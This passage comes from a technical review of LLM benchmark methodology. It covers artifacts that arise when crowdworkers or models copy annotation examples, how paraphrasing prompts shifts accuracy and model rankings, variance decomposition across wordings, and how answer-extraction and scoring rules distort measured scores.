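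Geva and colleagues had designed a test for the same ambiguity. They trained BERT, an earlier language model, on a benchmark without one writer's items and tested it on those items. A low score could mean that the writer's style was unfamiliar or that the writer's questions were hard. So they moved 10, 20 or 30% of that writer's items from the test set into the training set, and removed other training items to keep the training set the same size. A few examples should help a lot if the style was unfamiliar, but very little if the questions were hard. On two commonsense benchmarks, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the most productive writers. On MNLI, a later test of the same kind as SNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the differences there.

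The two training conditions in the table allow a rough version of this test, although the sizes of the training sets differ. On DROP's items without the pattern, adding such items to the training set raises the score from 31.8 to 78.9, so these questions weren't especially hard. The dominant pattern in DROP is "How many" followed by a unit such as yards or points, so training only on pattern items gave the model no examples with a name or a date as the answer. On Quoref, by contrast, T5-large scored 81.1 on questions without the pattern whether or not its training included more than 8,000 of them, which suggests that those questions are harder for it.

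The share q is also unknown. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that they had no collection of naturally occurring complex questions to compare with the benchmarks. Without one, we can tell that the instructions raised the share of questions about names, but not whether 60% is too high.

### Recent models

Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned two old models, T5 and BART. They trained them further on items from the benchmark itself, which gave the models thousands of chances to learn the pattern. Evaluators usually test current models without this training, though a developer may have trained a model on the benchmark's format. No published experiment appears to have repeated the pattern split on models from 2025 or later.

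The closest study is probably *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Two of these, PIQA and QASC, are also among the 14 in the earlier study. *BenchMarker* looked for shortcuts, which are cues in the answer options that let a model choose correctly without reading the question. It showed three strong models only the options and had them pick an answer and guess the question. It flagged an item if the models picked the right answer but guessed the wrong question.

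The second condition matters because a model can sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then answer it, which takes real knowledge. For this reason, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues against treating every success without the question as a flaw. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% remained flagged after the questions were compared.

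The flagged items were no easier than the others. Averaged over the benchmarks, the ten models got 73% of them right and 77% of the others, and removing the flagged items left the ranking unchanged. Careless writing had a larger effect. Items that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions had an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 84% for the rest, and removing them moved some models by two places in the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring about shortcuts in recent models, but cues in the answer options are different from a repeated way of asking the question. A copied pattern could still over-represent one kind of question without revealing any answers.

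### Items that language models write

Builders now often have a language model write the items, prompting it with the annotation instructions and a few *seed examples* in place of the examples for crowdworkers. Language models also copy from their instructions. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Their classifier, which again saw only the written sentences, labelled 86 to 96% of the models' sentences correctly, compared with 72% of the human ones. Some of the words that helped predict the label came from the prompt. "Someone" and "catch" both appear in its example of a possibly true sentence, and Llama's possibly true sentences contained "Someone" 4,092 times. Other repeated phrases did not come from the examples, such as "swimming in a pool", which appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's set.

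Answer options have a similar problem. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained to answer without seeing the question reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%. The same model scored 23% without that training, so the trained model got much of its accuracy from patterns it learned from other items. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, accuracy without the question was 61%.

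Reading a sample of machine-written items is not enough to find these problems. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a test of reasoning about negation. Researchers comparing them with the human-written originals often preferred the machine's versions because the items followed the guidelines more closely. But all five models tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last of the five on the human-written questions to first on the generated ones. The sets were small, so chance may explain part of the reordering, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of seed examples.

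Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) varied the number of seed examples given to *Bloom*, Anthropic's tool for generating tests of a model's behaviour. They used it to measure how often four Claude models favoured their own work when asked to judge. A single example raised the measured rate, and up to three more added little. Without any example, the model that wrote the tests chose a different but equally valid kind of scenario. The number of examples affected the models' scores more than their ranking, which was fairly stable, with a Kendall's W of 0.66 (0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means they are identical). In a separate experiment, politically charged examples led to charged questions at both ends of the spectrum.

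### Controls and their costs

The first control is to vary the examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of diverse items during collection and showing each writer a different random sample from it. Somebody has to review the pool, because early items may already contain the pattern and later writers may copy it. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) warns of the same loop when a language model receives its own earlier items as references. It generates five candidates for each item and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the references, so the builder pays for five items to get one. Leaving out the examples costs nothing at first and gave the most variety in the student experiment. But those students knew the field, and crowdworkers without examples would probably write more unusable items.

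*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 project, combined several measures for questions written by language models. Each prompt contained five examples drawn at random from a pool of ten, plus one of 15 suggested framings, such as a historical setting or a moral dilemma. An LLM judge then scored the questions from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those below 7. The project had begun with a dataset in which Claude 3 Haiku appeared to seek power in 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the machine-written ones. The average gap across categories, 23 points for that model, fell to 2 or 3 only when the researchers regenerated the questions and also told the writing model which topics the human questions covered. Matching the human set isn't always desirable, since the human questions also had faults.

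Telling the writing model to avoid overused words helps a little. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, tested this with five language models paraphrasing sentences from six datasets. The number of distinct words rose by roughly 2 to 10% in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but the increases were not statistically significant. Showing the models unusual earlier paraphrases, which works with crowdworkers, had no consistent effect on variety.

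The second control is to repeat the pattern count after every few hundred items, which takes minutes once the matching rule exists. Acting on the result is more expensive, because the builder has to pause, change the examples and pay for replacement items. Recording who wrote each item also helps, since one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Having a language model repair finished items is cheaper than replacing them, but risky. When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to correct writing errors in TruthfulQA, the share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the items acquired a new error.

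The third control is to report accuracy separately for items with and without the pattern. This needs no new answers from the model, but many benchmarks have too few items for it. At accuracies near 80%, a margin of error of 4 points on the gap takes about 770 items on each side. Builders should publish the annotation instructions along with the split, because a reader who has only the items can count common openings but can't tell which ones the writers copied. They should also choose the pattern from the instructions before they see any scores, since anyone who tries enough patterns on the finished results will find one with a large gap by chance.

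## Rewording the instructions and measuring how scores move

Even an evaluation set with varied items and a sensible mix of instruction types doesn't show how wording affects accuracy. To measure that effect, an evaluator writes a set of paraphrased instructions, runs the same items under each wording, and compares the accuracies.

### What to vary

An evaluator can change several parts of a prompt. The examples here use the invented problem about the baker's rolls.

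| Part that changes | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Solve: | Work out the answer to this problem: |
| Question | How many rolls remain? | How many rolls does the baker have left? |
| Surface of the text | How many rolls remain? | How mnay rolls remian? |
| Added context | (none) | You are an experienced accountant. |

A new task instruction applies to every item, so if it confuses a model, the overall score falls. New wordings of individual questions help on some items and hurt on others, and much of this cancels out in the average. Two experiments that "paraphrase the prompt" can therefore get very different results if one changes the task instruction and the other changes the questions.

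In multiple-choice tests, the answer options can also be reworded. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, replaced only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase. The accuracy of small models on a science test rose by about 8 points, though the gain depends on log-likelihood scoring.

It is best to make one kind of change at a time. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in sequence to Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered the score by about 45 points, far more than either change did alone, and the order also affected the score.

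### Writing the wordings

A few manually written wordings may be enough for a single instruction. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to imagine creatures from other planets, uses five. They differ only in the verb ("picture" or "envision"), the word for the creature and the phrase for the planet.

Writing larger sets of rewordings requires a language model. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo in three ways. First, they asked it to rephrase an existing instruction. Second, they had it describe the task and then write instructions from that description. Third, they split the second method into three separate calls, one of which included sample inputs and outputs. An annotator read all of the roughly 5,000 results and judged 90% valid on LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and 84% valid on BIG-bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.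 The second method produced the highest share of valid instructions on LMENTRY (96%) but the lowest on BIG-bench Hard (81%).

A model asked only to paraphrase will write in its own style, which may not be how users write. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, propose *user-grounded* paraphrases instead. The evaluator picks one way people's language varies, turns it into an explicit rule, and tells the model to change nothing else. They tried five such variations: prepositions, synonyms, active or passive voice, formal style, and African American English.

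When instructions are reworded in one way at a time, the evaluator knows what changed. Averaged over five types of rewording, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell by only 0.12% relative to the original, but it rose by 1.9% under formal style and fell by 1.6% under synonyms. Swings were larger within single subjects of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B lost nearly 12% of its accuracy on abstract algebra when the voice changed. With five types, nine models and many small subjects, some swings of that size could be due to chance.

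The term "user-grounded" slightly overstates the method, because Chataigner and colleagues took their rules from linguistic research and had no records of what users type. A builder who has collected a month of real requests to audit the mix of instructions can take wordings directly from those requests.

### Checking that nothing else changed

A paraphrase has to keep both the meaning and the answer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a second language model, the validator, to judge whether a reader who had seen only the new version would reach the original answer. Changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" passes, while changing "8 days" to "72 hours" fails. No person checked the validator's decisions, which matters because the size of the results depended on the models used. When other models served as generator, validator and judge, the share of problems on which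 at least one rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The order of the tested models from most to least fragile hardly changed.

Three annotators rated a sample of the paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote for Romanou and colleagues, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. To tell careful annotators from inattentive ones when nearly every rating is high, the researchers mixed in about 5% deliberately poor paraphrases. They also had GPT-5 judge questions altered with the four kinds of noise most likely to damage them, including split words and missing small words. It found that 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost something essential. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" or deleting the "of" between two quantities can break a question's logic.

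Automatic filters work for some kinds of paraphrase and not for others. Chataigner and colleagues compared their filter's decisions with human labels on 4,452 paraphrases. Among the paraphrases that passed the filter, 93% of the formal-style rewrites were valid, but only 43% of the changes of voice were. The human labels are also an uncertain standard. On synonyms, agreement between two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.16 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

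A change to the wording can preserve the correct answer and still be a poor test. Brittlebench's default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error, a far higher rate than most people's. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level noise reduced Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its code. Copying those words is a real failure, but the drop in accuracy shows little about how well the model programs.

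The evaluator also needs to know how much the answers vary when the instruction stays the same. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury ran an original instruction and three paraphrases three times each, and used the differences between runs of the original as a baseline. Eight small models had to sort news items into four categories and return the result in a strict format. Rewording the instruction mostly left the chosen categories unchanged but sometimes changed the format. Qwen2.5 7B gave usable output 99% of the time with the original instruction and 31% with two of the paraphrases. Many scoring rules would count the unusable outputs as wrong answers.

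The number of rewordings needed depends on the aim. Thakur and colleagues wanted to find every problem on which some rewording changed whether a model answered correctly. One random rewording revealed 30% of those problems, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%.

### Hundreds of templates on older models

Mizrahi and colleagues ran the largest early experiment, with 20 models, 39 tasks from three benchmarks and about 6.5 million answers. Sixteen were open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, small and old by current standards. The other four came from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. After filtering, each LMENTRY task had about 240 instruction templates and each BIG-bench Hard task about 175. The researchers ran each template on 100 items.

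To see whether different templates put the models in the same order, they calculated Kendall's W. Suppose m templates each rank n models, and let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives. If the templates agree, the best model collects all the low ranks and the worst all the high ones, so the sums spread out. If the templates disagree, the sums stay close to their mean R̄. The formula turns this spread into a number between 0 and 1:

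W = 12 × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / ( m² × (n³ − n) )

If three templates rank three models as A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C, the rank sums are 4 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C. Their squared deviations from the mean of 6 add up to 8, so Kendall's W = 12 × 8 / (9 × 24) = 0.44. With hundreds of templates, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

On the ten LMENTRY tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so the models' ranking under a randomly chosen template was a fairly poor guide to their ranking under another. On the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks, W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. For 15 of these 25 tasks, the researchers found two valid templates whose rankings disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on. Because every task has more than 15,000 pairs of templates to search, finding such a pair is weaker evidence of unstable rankings than the low values of W, which describe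 all the templates together.

On 14 further tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained. W ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, so machine-written paraphrases aren't the cause of the disagreement.

Some of the largest changes came from replacing a single word. Falcon 7B succeeded 81% of the time when asked to write a word that does not "contain" a given letter, but only 19% of the time when "have" replaced "contain". Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy by 46 points on average and lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, a smaller model in the same family, by 28. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 3% to 78% on a rhyming task when "the word" became "a word".

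These are selected examples, and some are based on few items. The missing-letter percentages are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one item for each letter of the alphabet. Even with 26 items, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 62 points. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" had opposite effects on two Flan-T5 models, so "lacks" isn't simply the clearer word.

The same experiment gives direct evidence that a benchmark's original instructions can inflate scores. Mizrahi and colleagues compared four OpenAI models' accuracy on ten LMENTRY tasks under the original instructions with their estimated average accuracy over all the paraphrases. The original instructions gave the higher score in 29 of the 40 combinations of model and task (72.5%). For davinci, the oldest of the four models, scores under the original instructions were 21 points higher on average, so they greatly overstated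 how well it did these tasks across different phrasings.

The pattern was much weaker for the open models. On the same ten tasks, the original instructions scored above the average in 89 of 160 combinations, or 56%. A few very poor paraphrases can also lower an average so much that most wordings beat it, so an original that beats the average may be no better than most other wordings. This could explain some of the 72.5%, though probably not a 21-point advantage.

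### Rewording the questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the task instruction, the answer options and their order fixed. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered all the versions.

On average, models gave more than one answer across the six versions of a question in 15 to 30% of cases, depending on the benchmark. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one wording of each question, then compared each model's original score with its 1,000 new ones. On MMLU, the original score was above the middle half of the new scores for 28 models, within it for five, and below it for one.

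This count of models is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Because each version has thousands of questions, the 1,000 scores lie very close together, and a model can fall outside the middle half by a fraction of a point. Average scores over all models and benchmarks were about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, which gives a rough idea of the size of the drop, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

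The rankings largely held, with Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. This statistic compares how many pairs of models keep their order with how many switch. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 of them switched. Part of this stability comes from the choice of models, whose average scores ran from 24% to 87%, because a change of a few points can't reorder models that are 20 points apart. Rewording each question separately also helps keep rankings stable, since it lets gains and losses cancel in a way that replacing one template for the whole test does not.

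### Brittlebench by kind of change

Romanou and colleagues compared rewording with other changes on newer models. The October 2026 version of Brittlebench sorts the changes into four groups:

- *Word-level noise* covers typing errors, missing small words, stray spaces, and split or merged words.
- *Padding* puts five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt.
- *Added context* is a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
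- *Paraphrase* covers three rewrites by GPT-4o, which change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or whatever the model likes.

For each group of changes, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost under the change that lowered it most, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
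|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0 |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by 6 to 9 points, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Machine paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points with the worst of the three paraphrases and gained slightly with one of the other two.

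Each figure is the largest loss in its group, so a group with more changes has more chances to include a large one. The word-level group has six changes and the paraphrase group has three. The average loss over the six word-level changes is smaller, at 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. Reporting the largest loss also hides gains. The two models with zeros in the last column gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points under every paraphrase.

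GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.66 points from paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal thinking, a setting that allows very little reasoning before it answers, so these figures probably understate what it can do. The margin of error is also wide. Resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, which overlaps slightly with Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 0 to 1.5.

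Another reason to be careful with GPT-5's result is that the model lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. Those changes included extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. A loss that hardly depends on the change may come from the test set-up rather than the new wording.

Reasoning step by step before answering made little difference to how many points Claude Opus 4.5 lost under three kinds of word-level noise. It lost an average of 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 points when it reasoned first. These losses are smaller than the ones in the table, perhaps partly because this comparison leaves out answers that the software could not read.

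Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Any swap between two models counts as an altered ranking, and some of the models had similar scores. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were 1.7 points apart on the original prompts. For the three paraphrases, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84 to 0.89. Swapping two pairs of neighbouring models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.89. Padding with new lines disrupted the order more, with a correlation of 0.63.

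### Separating difficult items from unstable ones

Romanou and colleagues tested the same items under several wordings, so they could separate the variation in a model's scores due to item difficulty from the variation due to wording.

Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model gets item i right, and p̄ the average of these shares over all N items. The variance of the individual marks, each 1 or 0, is p̄(1 − p̄), and it divides exactly:

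p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much correctness on the same item varies with the wording. An item that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second term.

Here is the calculation for four invented items under four wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p̄)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
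|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.094 |

The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of this, 0.156 comes from differences between items and 0.094 from wording, so wording accounts for 37.5%.

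The bottom row shows the accuracy under each wording, which ranges from 75% to 25%. If the model had got item 3 right under wording 4 instead of wording 1, every pᵢ would be the same and wording would still account for 37.5% of the variance, but accuracy would be 50% under all four wordings. The split therefore measures how unstable the individual answers are. Evaluators who want to know whether the benchmark score changes also need the bottom row.

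Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These percentages are hard to compare between models because the total variance depends on accuracy. If a model gets 96 of 100 items right under every wording and the other four right under half the wordings, wording contributes 0.01 to a total variance of 0.0196, or 51%. If a second model has the same four unstable items but gets 50 right and 46 wrong under every wording, wording still contributes 0.01, but the total is 0.2496, so the percentage is only 4%. The two models are equally unstable, so comparing the amounts of variance is better than comparing the percentages.

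The same applies to benchmarks. Wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels on these tests and now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing could also increase wording's share of the variance on GPQA. If a model guesses afresh under each wording of a four-option question, it will be right about a quarter of the time, and the question will add a lot to the variance attributed to wording.

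The split has two further limits, which its authors acknowledge. They ran each prompt once, so ordinary variation between runs counts as an effect of wording. The result also depends on the changes they chose, since a set with more typing errors would raise the wording term for every model.

### Why the results differ

Mizrahi and colleagues found that changing one word could reorder model rankings, while Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable across five rewrites of every question. The part of the prompt that changed explains much of the difference, but the models matter too. Most of the models Mizrahi and colleagues tested were small and followed instructions unreliably, and some instructions made them fail almost completely. Among the larger models in Lunardi and colleagues' results, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79). Newer models are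 still sensitive to some prompt changes. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell 17 times as much under the worst word-level noise as under the worst paraphrase, so a claim that a model is "robust to prompt changes" means little unless it specifies which changes. Some researchers also argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring rule.

Romanou and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the small losses from machine paraphrases. Models may cope well with rewording, or a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by replacing odd phrasing with the kind of standard phrasing that other models have seen often. The second explanation fits the two Llama 3.1 models that improved under every paraphrase. But it doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.1 70B lost 3.3 to 4.3 points under the same kinds of paraphrase when the prompt also contained worked examples, or why scores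 dropped in Lunardi and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases.

Thakur and colleagues compared rewordings of different lengths to see whether difficulty had an effect. Rewordings of about the same length as the original turned 19.6% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 28.9% for shorter rewordings and 34.7% for those more than twice as long. They conclude that the changes in correctness don't come from problems becoming easier. However, length is a crude measure of difficulty, since a short paraphrase can be harder than a long one. A better test would have people and language models reword the same questions, and then compare the scores. Lunardi and colleagues plan to use paraphrases written by users.

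### Whether the original wording flatters models

Some results that seem to show that published wordings inflate scores don't bear on the question. Thakur and colleagues report that strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain. Phi-4 answered 93.4% of GSM8K problems correctly in their original form, but it answered every rewording correctly for only 38.2% of them. With an average of about 20 rewordings per problem, a large fall is almost unavoidable. If each rewording independently made 5% of correct answers wrong, 36% would remain correct across all 20. A model that starts at 93.4% also has at most 6.6 points to gain, so it was bound to lose more than it gained even if the original wording had no advantage.

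Comparing the original wording with the average of the others avoids this problem. In that comparison, the original scored higher for the OpenAI models on LMENTRY and for most of Lunardi and colleagues' models. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) found more mixed results. It tested ten models that accept images or video with 61 task instructions, and compared the simplest instruction with the average over all 61, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of scores. Most of the open models did better with the simple instruction, by as much as 6.4 points. GPT-4o did worse with it on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 4.3 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on two of the three. Many of the 61 instructions add a demand or a role, such as answering like a careless student, so they are not all paraphrases of one another. The results are still evidence against assuming that the plainest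 or most familiar wording always gives the highest score.

A drop in accuracy when questions are reworded doesn't prove that a model memorised the test. Faghih and colleagues observed that models often fail a question in its original form and then answer a paraphrase correctly, which memorising the original wording can't explain.

Published wordings have probably raised scores somewhat more often than they have lowered them, but the size of the effect varies too much between models for a standard correction. An evaluator can measure the gap on a particular benchmark by running the original wording and a handful of checked paraphrases on the same items. Whether that gap is inflation depends on how people will phrase their requests. If they write short, careless messages, the average score over five polished paraphrases by GPT-4o may be no closer than the original score to the accuracy they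 will get.

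## Separating the effect of wording from errors in scoring

Rewording an instruction can lower a model's score even when the model still gets the same questions right, because the new wording changes the form of the answer and a rigid scoring rule gives the new form no credit. For example, a filter that takes the first number in the reply accepts a bare "22" for the problem about the baker's rolls, but rejects the same answer when the working comes first. If a model gives the short reply after "Solve:" and the long one after "Work out the answer to this problem:", its measured accuracy is lower with the second wording.

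Let cⱼ be the true accuracy under wording j. Let fⱼ be the share of all answers that are correct but get no credit, and gⱼ the share that are wrong but get credit. Then

measured accuracy under wording j = cⱼ − fⱼ + gⱼ

If f − g is the same under two wordings, the scoring errors cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. They distort the comparison when the rule scores answers to one wording incorrectly more often than answers to the other.

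### Extracting written answers

Harnesses often use a regular expression, a text pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, to extract the answer from a reply. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often this search failed on multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the search found no answer in 1.3% of the replies from Gemma 3 27B, 16.1% of those from Llama 3 8B and 47.4% of those from Llama 3 3B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it failed on 97.6% of the replies from EuroLLM 1.7B. If these failures count as wrong answers, Llama 3 3B cannot score above 52.6% on MMLU-Pro, even if all its answers are correct.

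Benchmarks differ in how they score unreadable replies. *StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, counts a reply as wrong if it contains several letters or no final choice. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the foundations of early reading, sends unreadable replies to an LLM judge and excludes from its accuracy calculation any that the judge cannot resolve. It also records which method scored each reply and reports how many replies it excluded.

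Measured accuracy can be misleading whether unreadable replies are counted as wrong or left out. Suppose the scoring rule can extract an answer from 85% of a model's replies, and 80% of those answers are right. Counting the other replies as wrong gives an accuracy of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, and leaving them out gives 80%. The first figure is too low if many of the unreadable replies are correct. The second is too high if the model tends to ramble on questions it would get wrong. An evaluator who compares two wordings should therefore report the share of readable replies for each, because a change in wording can alter that share without altering how many answers are correct.

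A lenient scoring rule can make the opposite mistake and credit a reply that doesn't deserve it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a reply in which the model named the correct category of software weakness, then contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. A rule that looked for the correct category anywhere in the reply would have given credit, but the audit's judge recorded that there was no answer. Wordings that encourage a model to write out its reasoning produce more of these passing mentions, so a lenient rule may favour those wordings.

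Some unreadable replies are real failures. A program that needed the strict format in Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment would have failed on most of one model's replies to two of the paraphrases. In that case it is best to report separate scores for correct content and correct format.

### Replacing log-likelihood scoring with a judge

Log-likelihood scoring avoids errors in reading replies, but the template still affects the score. Suppose a template specifies answers of the form "I have chosen option B", while the harness compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word. The model assigns most of the probability to "I", so all four letters are improbable, and the small differences between them may have little to do with the question. "A" can also gain probability because many English sentences begin with it.

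Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how their answers are scored. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the results both by the benchmark's usual rule and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked it whether the reply matched the correct answer. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were small commercial models from 2024 and early 2025.

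The largest change was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level of random guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best template under log-likelihood scoring gave about the same accuracy as the judge, so the lower scores from other templates probably understated the model's ability to answer the questions.

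Rankings also became more stable. For each benchmark, the table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, using the same models in both columns.

| | Models | Usual scoring rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

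Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates gave the same order. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the order still changed a good deal when the judge scored the answers. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for that benchmark with all seven models, but adding clearly stronger models makes any ranking look steadier.

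On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, both the answer format and the scoring changed, because the models wrote out their answers and a judge read them. The MATH results help to separate the two effects, because there the models wrote out their answers under both scoring rules. The usual rule for MATH, which simplified each expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one, gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The usual rule for NarrativeQA measures shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the correct answer is "50 years", and its rankings were less stable. A judge is therefore one way to accept every correct form of an answer, but a carefully written parser can do the same where the answers allow it.

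Older models showed the same effect. For Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored the answers. Scoring errors could therefore account for part of the sensitivity that Mizrahi and colleagues found in models of that period.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

The human labels collected by Hua and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the choice of template has a minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. A rigid scoring rule can't explain why the verdict changed on the remaining questions, because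 people read the answers.

Not all of these changes come from wording. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, and only eight of the 12 had different text around the question. The students agreed with each other less on NarrativeQA than on the other benchmarks, so some of the changed verdicts there may be marking errors.

Average accuracy can change little between templates even when many individual answers change. Suppose 14% of 1,000 questions are unstable, as on ARC-Challenge, and a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each of these 140 correctly under each template. The number of these it answers correctly has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.9, or about 0.6 percentage points of the overall score. This is close to the half point that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma 2.

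These results are good evidence that the wording of a template need not change a benchmark score much once the scoring is sound, but poor evidence that a model gives the same answer however a person words a question. The score is an average over many answers, so it is little guide to the single answer that someone who asks once depends on.

### The fragility grid

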